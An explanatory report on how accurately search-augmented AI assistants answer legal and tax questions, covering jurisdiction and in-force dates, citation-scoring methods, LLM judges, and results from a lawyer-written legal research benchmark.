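# How reliable AI assistants with web search are on legal and tax questions, and whether their sources can be checked

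## How an assistant with web search answers a legal or tax question

ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity are chat assistants, programs that reply in ordinary prose to what a person types. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text, which can answer many questions from what it learned in training. The training text ends on a fixed date, so the model can miss later changes to laws and tax rules. A search-augmented assistant can search the web while answering and base its reply on the pages it finds, usually with links to them.

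An assistant's answer to a legal or tax question may be wrong for the place where the reader lives or the period in question. Its links may also not work, or may lead to pages that don't support the sentence beside them or have no legal standing. An assistant can misstate a statute even when it links to the genuine text, or state the rule correctly while linking to a forum post.

### Who relies on these answers

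In September 2025 the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults, and more than half said they used AI to search the web (Laughlin, *Can you trust AI?*). Around half of the AI users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two thirds of the frequent users. Just over one in ten always or often relied on AI for legal advice, and one in six for finance.

*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, which the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6% of those 233 used nothing else, but chatbot users were less likely than the others to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%). The researchers recruited through an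 online panel, so the share of people with legal disputes who ask a chatbot is probably somewhat lower in the whole population.

Surveys disagree on how many Americans use or plan to use AI for their taxes. Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026) reports that 26% of US workers plan to use it for their returns, up from 11% a year earlier. Qlik's *Mid-Career Americans Emerge as AI-Power Users During the 2026 Tax Season* (2026) reports that 11% of people who must file use AI for tax help or plan to. Differences in the samples explain at least part of the gap. Adobe polled 1,010 full-time workers, 40% of whom filed as freelancers or entrepreneurs, a group that uses AI more. Qlik's pollster surveyed a national sample of 2,001, in which 2% of those aged 55 and over used AI for this purpose. Qlik's figure looks closer to the rate among the general public. Both companies sell AI products. Trust in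 AI for tax work may be falling. Accounting Today's *Fewer taxpayers trust AI for tax prep* (2026) reports that 37% of US filers would consider trusting AI over a tax professional, down from 43% in 2025.

These surveys mostly miss people who never open a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, while about half use chatbots.

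### What makes a legal or tax answer correct

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes from chats that some survey respondents shared. One respondent wrote, "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit", and asked what to do. On its own, that sentence lacks two facts a lawyer would need first.

The answer to a tenant's question about a deposit depends partly on the jurisdiction, the territory whose law governs the matter. In England, the Housing Act 2004 requires most private landlords to protect the deposit through an approved scheme, which offers a free way to settle disputes over it. Scotland has its own regulations, dating from 2011, and its own tribunal. Wales shared the English rules until 1 December 2022, when the Renting Homes (Wales) Act 2016 replaced them for most tenancies. If the question says only "UK", a tenant in Glasgow may get an answer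 that is correct only in England.

The Welsh change shows why the date matters as well. Every version of a rule has an in-force date, from which it applies, and the version that governs usually depends on when the facts occurred, not when somebody asks. For example, a single American filling in a 2025 tax return in spring 2026 could find three figures for the standard deduction, the amount most filers can subtract from their taxable income without listing expenses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, first announced $15,000 for 2025. Congress raised it to $15,750 in July of that year, and the figure for 2026 is $16,100. Only $15,750 is right for that return. An assistant working from memory might give $15,000, and one that favours the latest page might give $16,100. The second mistake is recency bias, which means applying the newest version of a rule when an older one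 governs the facts.

Sources also differ in legal authority. In a common-law country such as England or the United States, a statute passed by the legislature ranks above a regulation that a minister or agency makes under it. Courts decide what both mean, and can strike down a regulation that goes further than the statute allows. Statutes, regulations and court decisions are primary authority because they make the law. Official guidance ranks below them. A manual from HMRC, the UK tax authority, or an IRS publication sets out how officials read the rules. It is usually accurate and much easier to follow, but it does not bind a court. In *Zimmerman v. Commissioner* (1978), the United States Tax Court held that the authoritative sources of federal tax law are statutes, regulations and judicial decisions, not the agency's informal publications. Commentary by law firms, accountants and charities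 ranks below official guidance. Countries with civil codes tend to give a single court decision less formal weight.

Traceability is how well a reader can follow an answer's citations to a text that supports it and has legal weight. A tenant with an urgent dispute may well find a good guidance page more useful than the Act. But if the guidance turns out to be incomplete, the tenant needs a way to find the law that applies.

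### From the question to the cited answer

When the tenant types the deposit question into an assistant, the model first has to interpret it, and it may do so without asking where the home is. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from the internet connection. That works well for finding restaurants, but the deposit rules depend on where the flat is, and the tenant may since have moved across a border. The model can therefore assume the wrong jurisdiction or date before it searches. It can also accept a false premise at this stage, as ChatGPT and Copilot did when Which? asked them a question that deliberately included the wrong savings allowance.

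The assistant next chooses whether to search or answer from memory. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that, as a rule of thumb, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. A deposit rule can look stable even if it changed last spring. If the model skips the search, it may give the tenant law that no longer applies, stated as confidently as the rest of the answer.

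*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested how well five commercial models judge when to search, using 400 multiple-choice questions, some on common knowledge and some on news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions, while Mistral Small searched on just 20%. Even for the two that searched most, the score for searching when they should fell from about 0.72 to 0.57–0.58 on news questions without an explicit time cue. The study didn't test legal questions, and stronger models may do better, but a tenant asking about the law has little reason to include a date.

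If the model searches, it turns the question into queries. OpenAI says ChatGPT rewrites a prompt into one or more targeted queries, reads the first results and then sends narrower queries. With the memory feature on, it may add facts saved from earlier chats to the queries. A rewritten query can leave out a detail that decides the case, such as the fact that the person was a lodger in the landlord's own home.

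The search tool then returns results with text from the pages. In Anthropic's version, each result has an address, a title, the content and the date the site was last updated. No field gives the date a rule came into force. The update date doesn't show whether a rule is current, because a page edited last week may still describe a repealed provision, and a statute unchanged for ten years can still be law. The results that best match a query are also not necessarily the sources lawyers rank highest. A blog post that repeats the tenant's own words is likely to match better than a section of an Act, so the model may start from commentary, or from the right kind of document for the wrong country.

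Some models answer from these results alone, while others open the pages and read further. OpenAI lists three actions for its search tool: running a search, opening a page and looking for text within a page. Only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can do the last two. Reading further matters more in law than in most fields, because legislation often puts a rule, its definitions and its exceptions in different sections. An excerpt can contain the rule but leave out the exception that decides the case. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code to filter the results before reading them, which reduces cost and irrelevant text but could also remove a relevant exception.

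The model then writes an answer using the retrieved documents rather than its memory alone, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Legal research products also use RAG, with collections that a publisher controls. RAG makes the model less dependent on memory, but the model can still misread a page or fill a gap between two pages with something it retained from training. Sometimes the best reply is to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that no reliable answer turned up. Search can make the model less likely to do so. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on questions that had an answer but harmed abstention on those that did not. The unanswerable questions included some with false premises and some with too little context. The bare deposit question also has too little context.

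The citations come last. A citation can be misgrounded, meaning that it points to a real source that does not support the claim, or it can give a fabricated address. Even a sound citation may show little of its source. Anthropic's format quotes at most 150 characters, about one short sentence, which is seldom enough for a rule and its conditions. OpenAI's tool often consults more pages than it cites, so the links do not show every source that influenced the answer. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells them to open the source and check.

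### Deep research mode

In deep research mode, the assistant searches and reads in many rounds before it writes a long report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may first ask clarifying questions, then proposes a research plan that the user can edit. The user can interrupt the research to change its focus or sources. The report includes a list of sources and a history of the research. Microsoft describes runs of several minutes in which the model may open and read many pages, and lists legal research among the uses.

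For the tenant, the clarifying questions may be the most valuable part, since they can prompt the tenant to say which jurisdiction the flat is in. The user can also confine the search to chosen sites, such as the government's own database of legislation. Both safeguards depend on the user. If no one corrects a mistaken assumption that the flat is in England, each round of queries builds on it, and the result is a longer and better-documented answer based on the wrong jurisdiction's law.

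Assistants that read more do not always give more reliable links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) classed 10.7% of the web addresses from two deep research agents as fabricated, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search-augmented models. However, one of the two agents accounted for the difference.

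The modes are becoming less distinct. OpenAI has distinguished a quick search, which passes on the top results, from "agentic" search, in which a reasoning model studies what it finds and decides whether to keep searching. So even an ordinary chat with a reasoning model can involve several rounds of searching.

### Why the product matters

Two people using ChatGPT may have different models and search settings. In April 2026 everyone got GPT-5.3 Instant by default, while paying subscribers could also choose GPT-5.4 Thinking. Search may start automatically or only when the user selects it, and each plan has its own usage limits. When Which? ran its tests in 2025, Laughlin noted that search and deep research were often off by default. An employer can also disable search. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a version, used in some workplaces, that reads OpenAI's stored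 copies of pages instead of the live web. Those copies might not include a very recent change in the law.

Researchers often use the programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model, instead of the app. This is faster and easier to repeat, but the API has its own settings. One of OpenAI's interfaces has a model that always searches before replying, and another lets the model decide whether to search. Anthropic's main interface attaches citations to every web search, while its service for building agents runs searches without citations.

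Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times through the API and five times through the consumer app. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, with gaps from 1.9 to 4.6 points across the systems. The ranking of the systems also changed, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two orders, where 1 would mean no change. The accuracy gap barely changed when the team added approximate copies of the hidden instructions that the apps place before each question. The tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and social bias, with search turned off or, for Gemini, with an instruction not to use it. The gap for legal questions with search on could be larger or smaller.

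An assistant with web search can cite different pages each time it answers the same question. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 health questions to GPT-5.4, three times each in ChatGPT and three times through the API. For each pair of answers, they measured the share of all cited pages that appeared in both. The overlap was only 17–18% between two runs by the same route and 10.9% between ChatGPT and the API. The medical content varied far less, with an overlap of about 62% within one route and 59% between the two. If legal questions behave the same way, which nobody has shown, two tenants could receive much the same advice with mostly different links. An audit that collects one answer per question through the API would then be checking sources that few ChatGPT users see.

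## How accuracy and traceability are scored

Researchers have several ways to score a cited answer, and the same answer can do well on one and badly on another. A UK tax question shows how. Suppose someone who pays income tax at the higher rate sold shares in January 2026 and asks an assistant how much capital gains tax is due on a taxable gain of £10,000. (The taxable gain is what remains after losses and the year's £3,000 tax-free allowance.)

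The official page *Capital Gains Tax rates and allowances* lists rates of 18% and 24% for individuals from 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026. Under section 1I of the Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992, anyone with income taxable at a higher rate pays 24%, so the tax on a taxable gain of £10,000 is £2,400. These rates took effect on 30 October 2024, according to HMRC's *Changes to the rates of Capital Gains Tax* (2024). Before then, the higher rate on shares was 20%, and the tax would have been £2,000.

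### Five checks on a cited answer

The first test is whether the cited page exists and opens, which software can check, though not perfectly. Rao and colleagues requested every cited address and looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed an address as a dead link if the archive held a copy and as fabricated if it didn't, so a real page that fails to open and was never archived counts as fabricated. They excluded pages that blocked their software, because 99.7% of those they tried in a real browser were live. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, scored blocked and paywalled pages as failures. This difference matters for legal questions because much of the best legal commentary is behind a paywall.

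The cited page also has to support the claim, not just be on the right topic. A guide to reporting a capital gain is relevant to the share question, but it doesn't support a figure of 24% unless it includes that rate. Onweller and colleagues scored relevance and factual support separately. The leading commercial models cited relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported the specific claims only 39–77% of the time.

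Next, the source needs legal authority in the right jurisdiction. Software can't judge this without some knowledge of law. For the January sale, the Act has that authority. HMRC's manual ranks below it, but page *CG10245* refers to sections 1H to 1J of the Act, so a reader can reach the law from there in one more step. A forum post has no authority. An IRS publication is official, but it doesn't apply to a UK gain.

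The rule must also have been in force on the relevant date, which a link to the statute doesn't guarantee. The government's legislation website keeps old versions. For example, a link to section 1H of the Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act as it stood on 6 April 2021 opens the old text under a notice that a later version has replaced it. The site also warns that its revised texts may not be fully up to date. The rates page is only guidance, but it lists the rates for each period, so it is the quicker way to confirm what applied in January 2026.

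Finally, the conclusion has to follow from the source and the user's facts. Scotland has its own income tax bands, and a Scottish taxpayer with a salary of £47,000 in 2025–26 pays the Scottish higher rate. But Section 1J requires capital gains tax to be calculated as if the person were not a Scottish taxpayer. Under the bands used in England, they still have £3,270 of the basic-rate band left, so the tax on a £10,000 taxable gain is about £2,204. An assistant could cite the right Act, quote it accurately and still wrongly answer £2,400 by applying the higher capital gains tax rate to the whole gain.

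### One question, four answers

The four answers below to the original question are invented, but the old official page in one of them is real. *Changes to Capital Gains Tax rates* (2016) is a government policy paper that announced the cut from 28% to 20%. Its title is almost the same as that of the 2024 paper announcing the rise to 24%, but it contains nothing about that rise.

| Answer | Opens | Supports the claim | Has authority | In force in January 2026 | Conclusion follows | Figure |
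|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,400, with a dead link | No | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Right |
| £2,400, citing a forum post that gives the 24% rate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Right |
| £2,000, citing the 2016 policy paper | Yes | Yes | Official, not binding | No | Yes | Wrong |
| £2,400, citing sections 1H and 1I in their current version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |

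Counting passed checks would be a poor way to rank these answers, because the wrong one passes at least three and the right one with the dead link passes none that anyone can confirm. The wrong answer is also the most dangerous for a careful user, because someone who clicks its link finds a government page with the same 20% rate, feels reassured and underpays by £400. Real assistants have quoted expired capital gains rates in consumer tests.

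### Correct, grounded or neither

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI research products for lawyers, has the most detailed scheme for scoring legal answers. It first classifies each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. An answer is correct if it is accurate and relevant, even if it is incomplete. It is incorrect if it contains any false information, and a refusal if the tool declines or gives an irrelevant reply.

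They then coded the correct answers for groundedness:

- **Grounded:** the key statements have valid references to relevant legal documents.
- **Misgrounded:** the key statements have citations, but the source doesn't support them or doesn't apply.
- **Ungrounded:** the key statements have no citations.

Their example is an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that decided the point. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it has no citation.

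The codes combine into three outcomes. An answer is accurate if it is correct and grounded, hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. Some companies count only invented cases as hallucinations, so a product can have few hallucinations by its maker's definition and many by this one.

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the documents the model retrieved, whatever those documents are. The £2,000 answer is grounded by that standard. Magesh and colleagues would call it hallucinated because it is incorrect, and they would give an invented statute the same label. Their label is more useful to a taxpayer, but it doesn't show that the model reported its source faithfully and went wrong in choosing it.

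The answer citing the statute is accurate. The forum and dead-link answers are harder to classify because Magesh's team designed the scheme for legal databases, where links generally lead to real legal documents. An answer citing a forum post that gives the right rate makes no false claim about its source, so "incomplete" seems the fairest label. The same label probably fits an answer with a dead link to a page that once gave the rate. A fabricated address is worse because the assistant has presented support that never existed.

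### Citation precision and recall

Most audits of citations use two measures that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Liu's team included even obvious statements, on the grounds that what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

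citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when no single citation fully supports the statement but its citations together do.

Suppose an assistant answers the share question in four sentences, all of them true. The first gives the two rates for 2025–26 and cites the official rates page, which fully supports them. The second states that £2,400 is due, with no citation. The third gives the £3,000 allowance and the payment deadline, with two citations that each support half of the sentence. The fourth says that transfers between spouses are usually tax-free and cites the rates page, which doesn't cover this. The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count towards precision, which is 75%.

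An answer can also score 100% on both precision and recall when its source is outdated or lacks legal authority, because neither measure takes account of these things. The £2,000 answer would do so if it were a single sentence about the 20% rate with a link to the 2016 paper. So would a one-sentence answer that gives the 24% rate and cites the forum post.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four search engines and found that the ones whose answers people rated more helpful had less precise citations. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to treat users' ratings as evidence of good sourcing.

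Figures from different audits are often not comparable, even when they share a name. For precision, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) requires only that a cited passage support some key points of a statement, which is a much easier test than full support. Onweller's software applies a citation at the end of a passage of an answer to all the uncited sentences before it, whereas Liu's team counted only citations within the sentence. An assistant that puts one link at the end of each paragraph would score far better under Onweller's rule.

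### Partial credit and the all-pass score

For longer answers, lawyers often write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. With partial credit, an answer earns marks for each point it covers. Suppose the rubric for the question about shares gives equal marks for the allowance, the reporting method, the payment deadline and the rate. An answer that gets only the rate wrong would earn 75%, but a taxpayer who relied on it would still pay the wrong amount.

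The all-pass score counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Legal Research Bench*, a set of 413 questions on US law written by practising attorneys. The attorneys also wrote the criteria, each of which is necessary for a correct answer and which together are sufficient. They weighted each criterion from one to three points, so an answer can also get a partial-credit score. A separate source check fails the whole answer if any cited web address is invalid, so the £2,400 answer with the dead link would score zero.

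All-pass scores fall quickly as rubrics get longer. If an answer meets each of *n* criteria with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected all-pass rate is:

all-pass rate = pⁿ

If *p* is 0.9 and a question has nine criteria, the chance of meeting all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. It rises to 63% if *p* is 0.95 and 91% if *p* is 0.99. A model can therefore meet 90% of the criteria and still fail most questions.

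The independence assumption underestimates how often real answers meet every criterion. The 13 models in Legal Research Bench earned about 79% of the available marks on average. With the benchmark's average of 9.4 criteria per question, the formula predicts an all-pass rate of about 11%, but the actual rate was 27%. This is probably because mistakes cluster. An answer that starts from the wrong state's law misses many criteria at once, while an easy question may produce no mistakes. The all-pass rate still fell as rubrics got longer, from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on those with thirteen or more.

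All-pass scores are hard to compare between benchmarks because a low score may partly reflect a long rubric. The all-pass score suits a lawyer who has to rely on the whole answer. It can be too strict for a tenant who needs to know whether to contact the deposit scheme and loses little if the answer omits a supporting case. It would help the tenant more to know how often the central conclusion was right, but few studies report this separately.

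### Language models as judges

Lawyers are slow and expensive graders, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers against the rubric. Researchers can check the judge by having lawyers mark a sample of the same answers. The simplest measure is the share of marks on which they agree, but two graders who both pass most items will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

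κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with the majority view of three attorneys on 341 rubric items, and the two agreed on 87.4%. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the items and the attorneys passed 67.7%. By chance, both would pass an item 0.663 × 0.677 of the time and both would fail it 0.337 × 0.323 of the time, for a total of 0.558. Kappa is (0.874 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or about 0.715.

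Kappa depends heavily on how unevenly the marks split between pass and fail, a problem that *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* discusses. If both graders had passed 90% of items, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 87.4% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.30. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the pass rates.

Scoring by an LLM judge needs a human baseline, because lawyers disagree with one another. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, two experts reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.589, and the better LLM judges agreed with the experts about as closely. A judge can't be expected to agree with experts much more than they agree with each other.

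An LLM judge that agrees with human raters on most answers can still bias an accuracy score if its errors mostly go one way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers about statutes, an LLM judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted, often because it was correct but lacked detail. The human raters passed 72% of the answers and the judge 62%, so reporting only the judge's marks would have understated the model's accuracy by ten percentage points.

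### Abstentions and repeated runs

A study should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that readers can work out accuracy both across all questions and among only those answered. The two rates can rank assistants differently. Suppose one assistant answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another answers 60, gets 54 right and abstains on 40. Across all questions, the first is more accurate, at 70% against 54%. Among the questions each one answered, the second is more accurate, at 90% against 70%, and it gave 6 wrong answers where the first gave 30.

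In Liu's audit, one search engine declined 22.7% of the questions, while the other three declined fewer than 0.5%. Magesh's team reported the hallucination rate both for all questions and for those that received a direct answer. Both rates were needed because one product gave incomplete replies to more than 60% of the questions, which kept its overall rate low.

Giving zero for both wrong answers and abstentions rewards guessing. One remedy is to give one point for a right answer and none for an abstention, and to subtract *c* points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of three points, that threshold is 75%. The right penalty depends on how much an error harms the user, and a missed court deadline does more harm than a small overpayment of tax. Sometimes the assistant needs more facts. If the person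 selling shares had not mentioned their income, the best reply would have been to ask about it or to explain when each rate applies, but a rubric that accepts only £2,400 would penalise that reply.

The margin of error on a score should also include variation between runs. Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question, so the standard error of 2.4 percentage points on their top score of 42.9% reflects only the choice of questions. With 40 questions instead of 413, the standard error would be nearly 8 points, so a small test can rarely distinguish between two assistants with similar accuracy.

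Running every question several times also shows whether an assistant makes the same mistakes each time. An assistant with an average score of 80% might answer four fifths of the questions correctly in every run and the rest wrongly in every run. Or it might have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, in which case it would get only about a third of the questions right in all five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). Asking twice can warn a user of the second kind of unreliability, because the answers may differ, but with the first kind it only produces the same mistake again.

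## Tests with questions and answer keys written by lawyers

One way to measure how often an assistant gets the law right is to have lawyers write the questions, answers and marking criteria. Legal Research Bench, the source of several figures in the previous section, uses this method to test models that can search. Drozdov and colleagues built it at Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, and published the results in October 2026.

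Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote the 413 questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and comes with a rubric, a reference answer and a list of supporting sources. At least one other attorney from the group reviewed each question, and the team kept only those with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. The writers invented new facts for each question so that a model couldn't just recall a published answer. Where the law might change, they specified the date for which the answer should be correct.

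One of the five published questions concerns a Virginia haulage company that leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail after four months, the manufacturer goes bankrupt without honouring its warranty, and the haulier stops paying. The issues are whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. The answer to both is no. Under section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code, a business's promises under this kind of lease become irrevocable once it accepts the goods. The rubric for this question has twelve criteria.

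Each model worked as an agent, choosing which tools to use and when to stop. It had five tools: web search, a search of US court opinions, a page reader, a way to query documents it had already fetched, and one for submitting the answer. Runs could last up to three hours, but 95% finished within about 50 minutes. Scoring was all-pass with a source check, which failed an answer if a link had an invalid address or led to the wrong authority.

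### What the models scored

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first among the thirteen models, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. With partial credit, it earned 85.4% of the marks. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Fully correct | Marks earned with partial credit | Fully correct without tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 28.7 |
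| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 at the top of the ranking could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and failed 39 that GPT-5.5 passed.

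Across all thirteen models, 27.2% of answers were fully correct. Another 29.5% missed at least one criterion with the top weight of three points, which the attorneys gave to the central legal conclusion. A further 4.3% met every criterion but failed the source check, and the remaining 39% or so missed only lower-weighted criteria. So about 70% of answers met all the top-weighted criteria, a much more encouraging figure for someone who mainly wants to know their legal position.

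Only 31.5% of answers met every criterion, and about one in seven of those (4.3% of all answers) still failed because of a serious citation problem. A reader who checked only the legal content of these failed answers would have found nothing wrong.

Scores also varied by area of law. The average score was 44.2% for health law and 32.2% for administrative and regulatory law, but only 14.9% for family law, where the best model reached 24.4%. Questions that required the model to reconcile several authorities, for example by comparing states or resolving conflicting precedents, had a pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest, and every model did worse on them. These questions had slightly fewer criteria than the others, so longer rubrics don't explain the gap. Questions about whether a rule was still good law scored close to the average.

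### What the tools contributed

Drozdov and colleagues also ran every model without tools, in a single attempt. The average all-pass rate fell from 27.2% to 4.7%, and the weakest model with tools scored higher than the strongest without them. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped the most, by 34.1 percentage points, so its lead came from finding and reading the law rather than from remembering more of it.

A model without tools has to produce web addresses from memory, so it may fail the source check even when it gets the law right. That can't fully explain the lower scores, because the answers also included less of the required content, with partial credit falling by 25.6 points on average. The comparison simultaneously removed web search, case-law search and the ability to work in several steps, so it doesn't show how much web search alone would help.

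Among models that had the tools, using them more did not predict a better score. Kimi K2.6 made almost four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 but got about a third as many answers fully right. Most models mainly searched the web, while Claude Opus 4.8 split its searches about equally between the web and court opinions.

On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls, 117 of them web searches, while the five models that passed made between 37 and 45 calls each. Kimi's answer met all twelve criteria but failed the source check because it cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the court opinions and earned 76% of the marks. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but missed one criterion. All three answers counted as wrong.

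### From 85% of the marks to 43% of the answers

Claude Opus 4.8 met 85.4% of the rubric criteria. If its errors were independent, it would meet every criterion in a rubric of average length (9.4 criteria) about 23% of the time (0.854^9.4 ≈ 0.23). It met every criterion on 42.9% of the questions, nearly twice that rate.

As with the average for all the models, the most likely reason is that errors cluster in certain questions. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with a 98% chance of meeting each criterion, and half are hard, with a 72.8% chance. The average chance would still be 85.4%, but the model would pass about 83% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones, or 44% overall, which is very close to the real score. The thirteen models also tended to pass and fail the same questions, which supports this explanation. The correlation between two models' results on a question was 0.40,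 where 0 would mean no relationship.

Differences in rubric length raise the expected pass rate too. If half the rubrics had 5 criteria and half had 14, independent errors would give a pass rate of about 28%, because the short rubrics would raise the rate more than the long ones would lower it. The benchmark's rubrics have from 1 to 31 criteria.

The comparison is also rough because the 85.4% is a share of marks, not criteria, and some criteria carry three times as many marks as others. The 42.9% also excludes answers that met every criterion but failed the source check, so the gap between the formula and the rubric results alone is somewhat wider than these figures suggest.

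Because of this clustering, an 85% average is more likely to mean that many answers are complete and others miss a good deal than that every answer is slightly flawed. Users usually can't tell which kind of answer their question got.

### Whether all-pass grading is too harsh

Claude Opus 4.8's answer on the trailers illustrates the case against all-pass grading, because it met eleven of twelve criteria with sound sources but received no credit.

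Drozdov and colleagues reply that the attorneys included only criteria that a correct answer must meet. About 41% of failures missed a top-weighted criterion. Many of the other failures lacked a specific statute, a controlling authority or a required interpretation, which are not minor details in legal research. On the benchmark's website, Drozdov and colleagues add that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound while leaving out a critical point.

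This is a good reply for a lawyer who has to advise a client. But the paper reports no score for lawyers under the same rules, so readers can't tell how often an attorney with three hours and the same tools would meet every criterion another attorney wrote. A score of 42.9% would be much closer to lawyers' own performance if that figure were 60% than if it were 95%.

A rubric may also mark down an answer that reaches a defensible result through different reasoning. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed methods for grading open-ended legal answers and found no study that had tested automatic graders on such answers. The problem is probably smaller here than in law exams, since the team chose questions with objective answers. But those questions leave out much of what lawyers do, such as weighing strategy or advising when the law is unsettled.

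All-pass grading can also be too lenient. The criteria list what an answer must contain, so an answer could meet them all and still include a false statement elsewhere. Long answers leave more room for such errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words per answer, compared with 536 for the attorneys' reference answers. The source check can also pass a citation to an authority that doesn't support the claim, as long as the link leads to that authority.

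Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge showed an extreme form of this kind of leniency. It had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a public-procurement exam, and it gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are a very small sample, and the exam has little in common with US legal research, but the study shows that an LLM judge can miss an error that decides the case even when it has a detailed rubric.

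### How well the judge agreed with attorneys

Drozdov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark all the answers. They chose it after having three attorneys and three models mark 45 answers to 15 questions, criterion by criterion. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority 87.4% of the time, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the majority just as often as GPT-5.4, but it wrongly failed criteria more than three times as often as it wrongly passed them. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 7.0% of criteria and wrongly passed 5.6%. This difference matters because an answer had to pass every criterion to count as correct, so a single wrongly failed criterion would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

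It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.4 marks more reliably than an attorney. As Nagl points out, the two percentages are not like for like, because one measures agreement with a majority and the other agreement between individuals. A majority of three is a steadier standard than any one person. (The benchmark's website describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, but the paper's detailed results label it as agreement between pairs.)

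When three attorneys mark a pass-or-fail criterion, they either all agree or split two to one. Their pairwise agreement of 83.4% therefore means that they were unanimous on about 75% of criteria, and that on average each attorney sided with the majority about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority less often, 87.4% of the time, but the attorneys' figure is inflated because each of them helped to form the majority. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to mark roughly as an additional attorney would.

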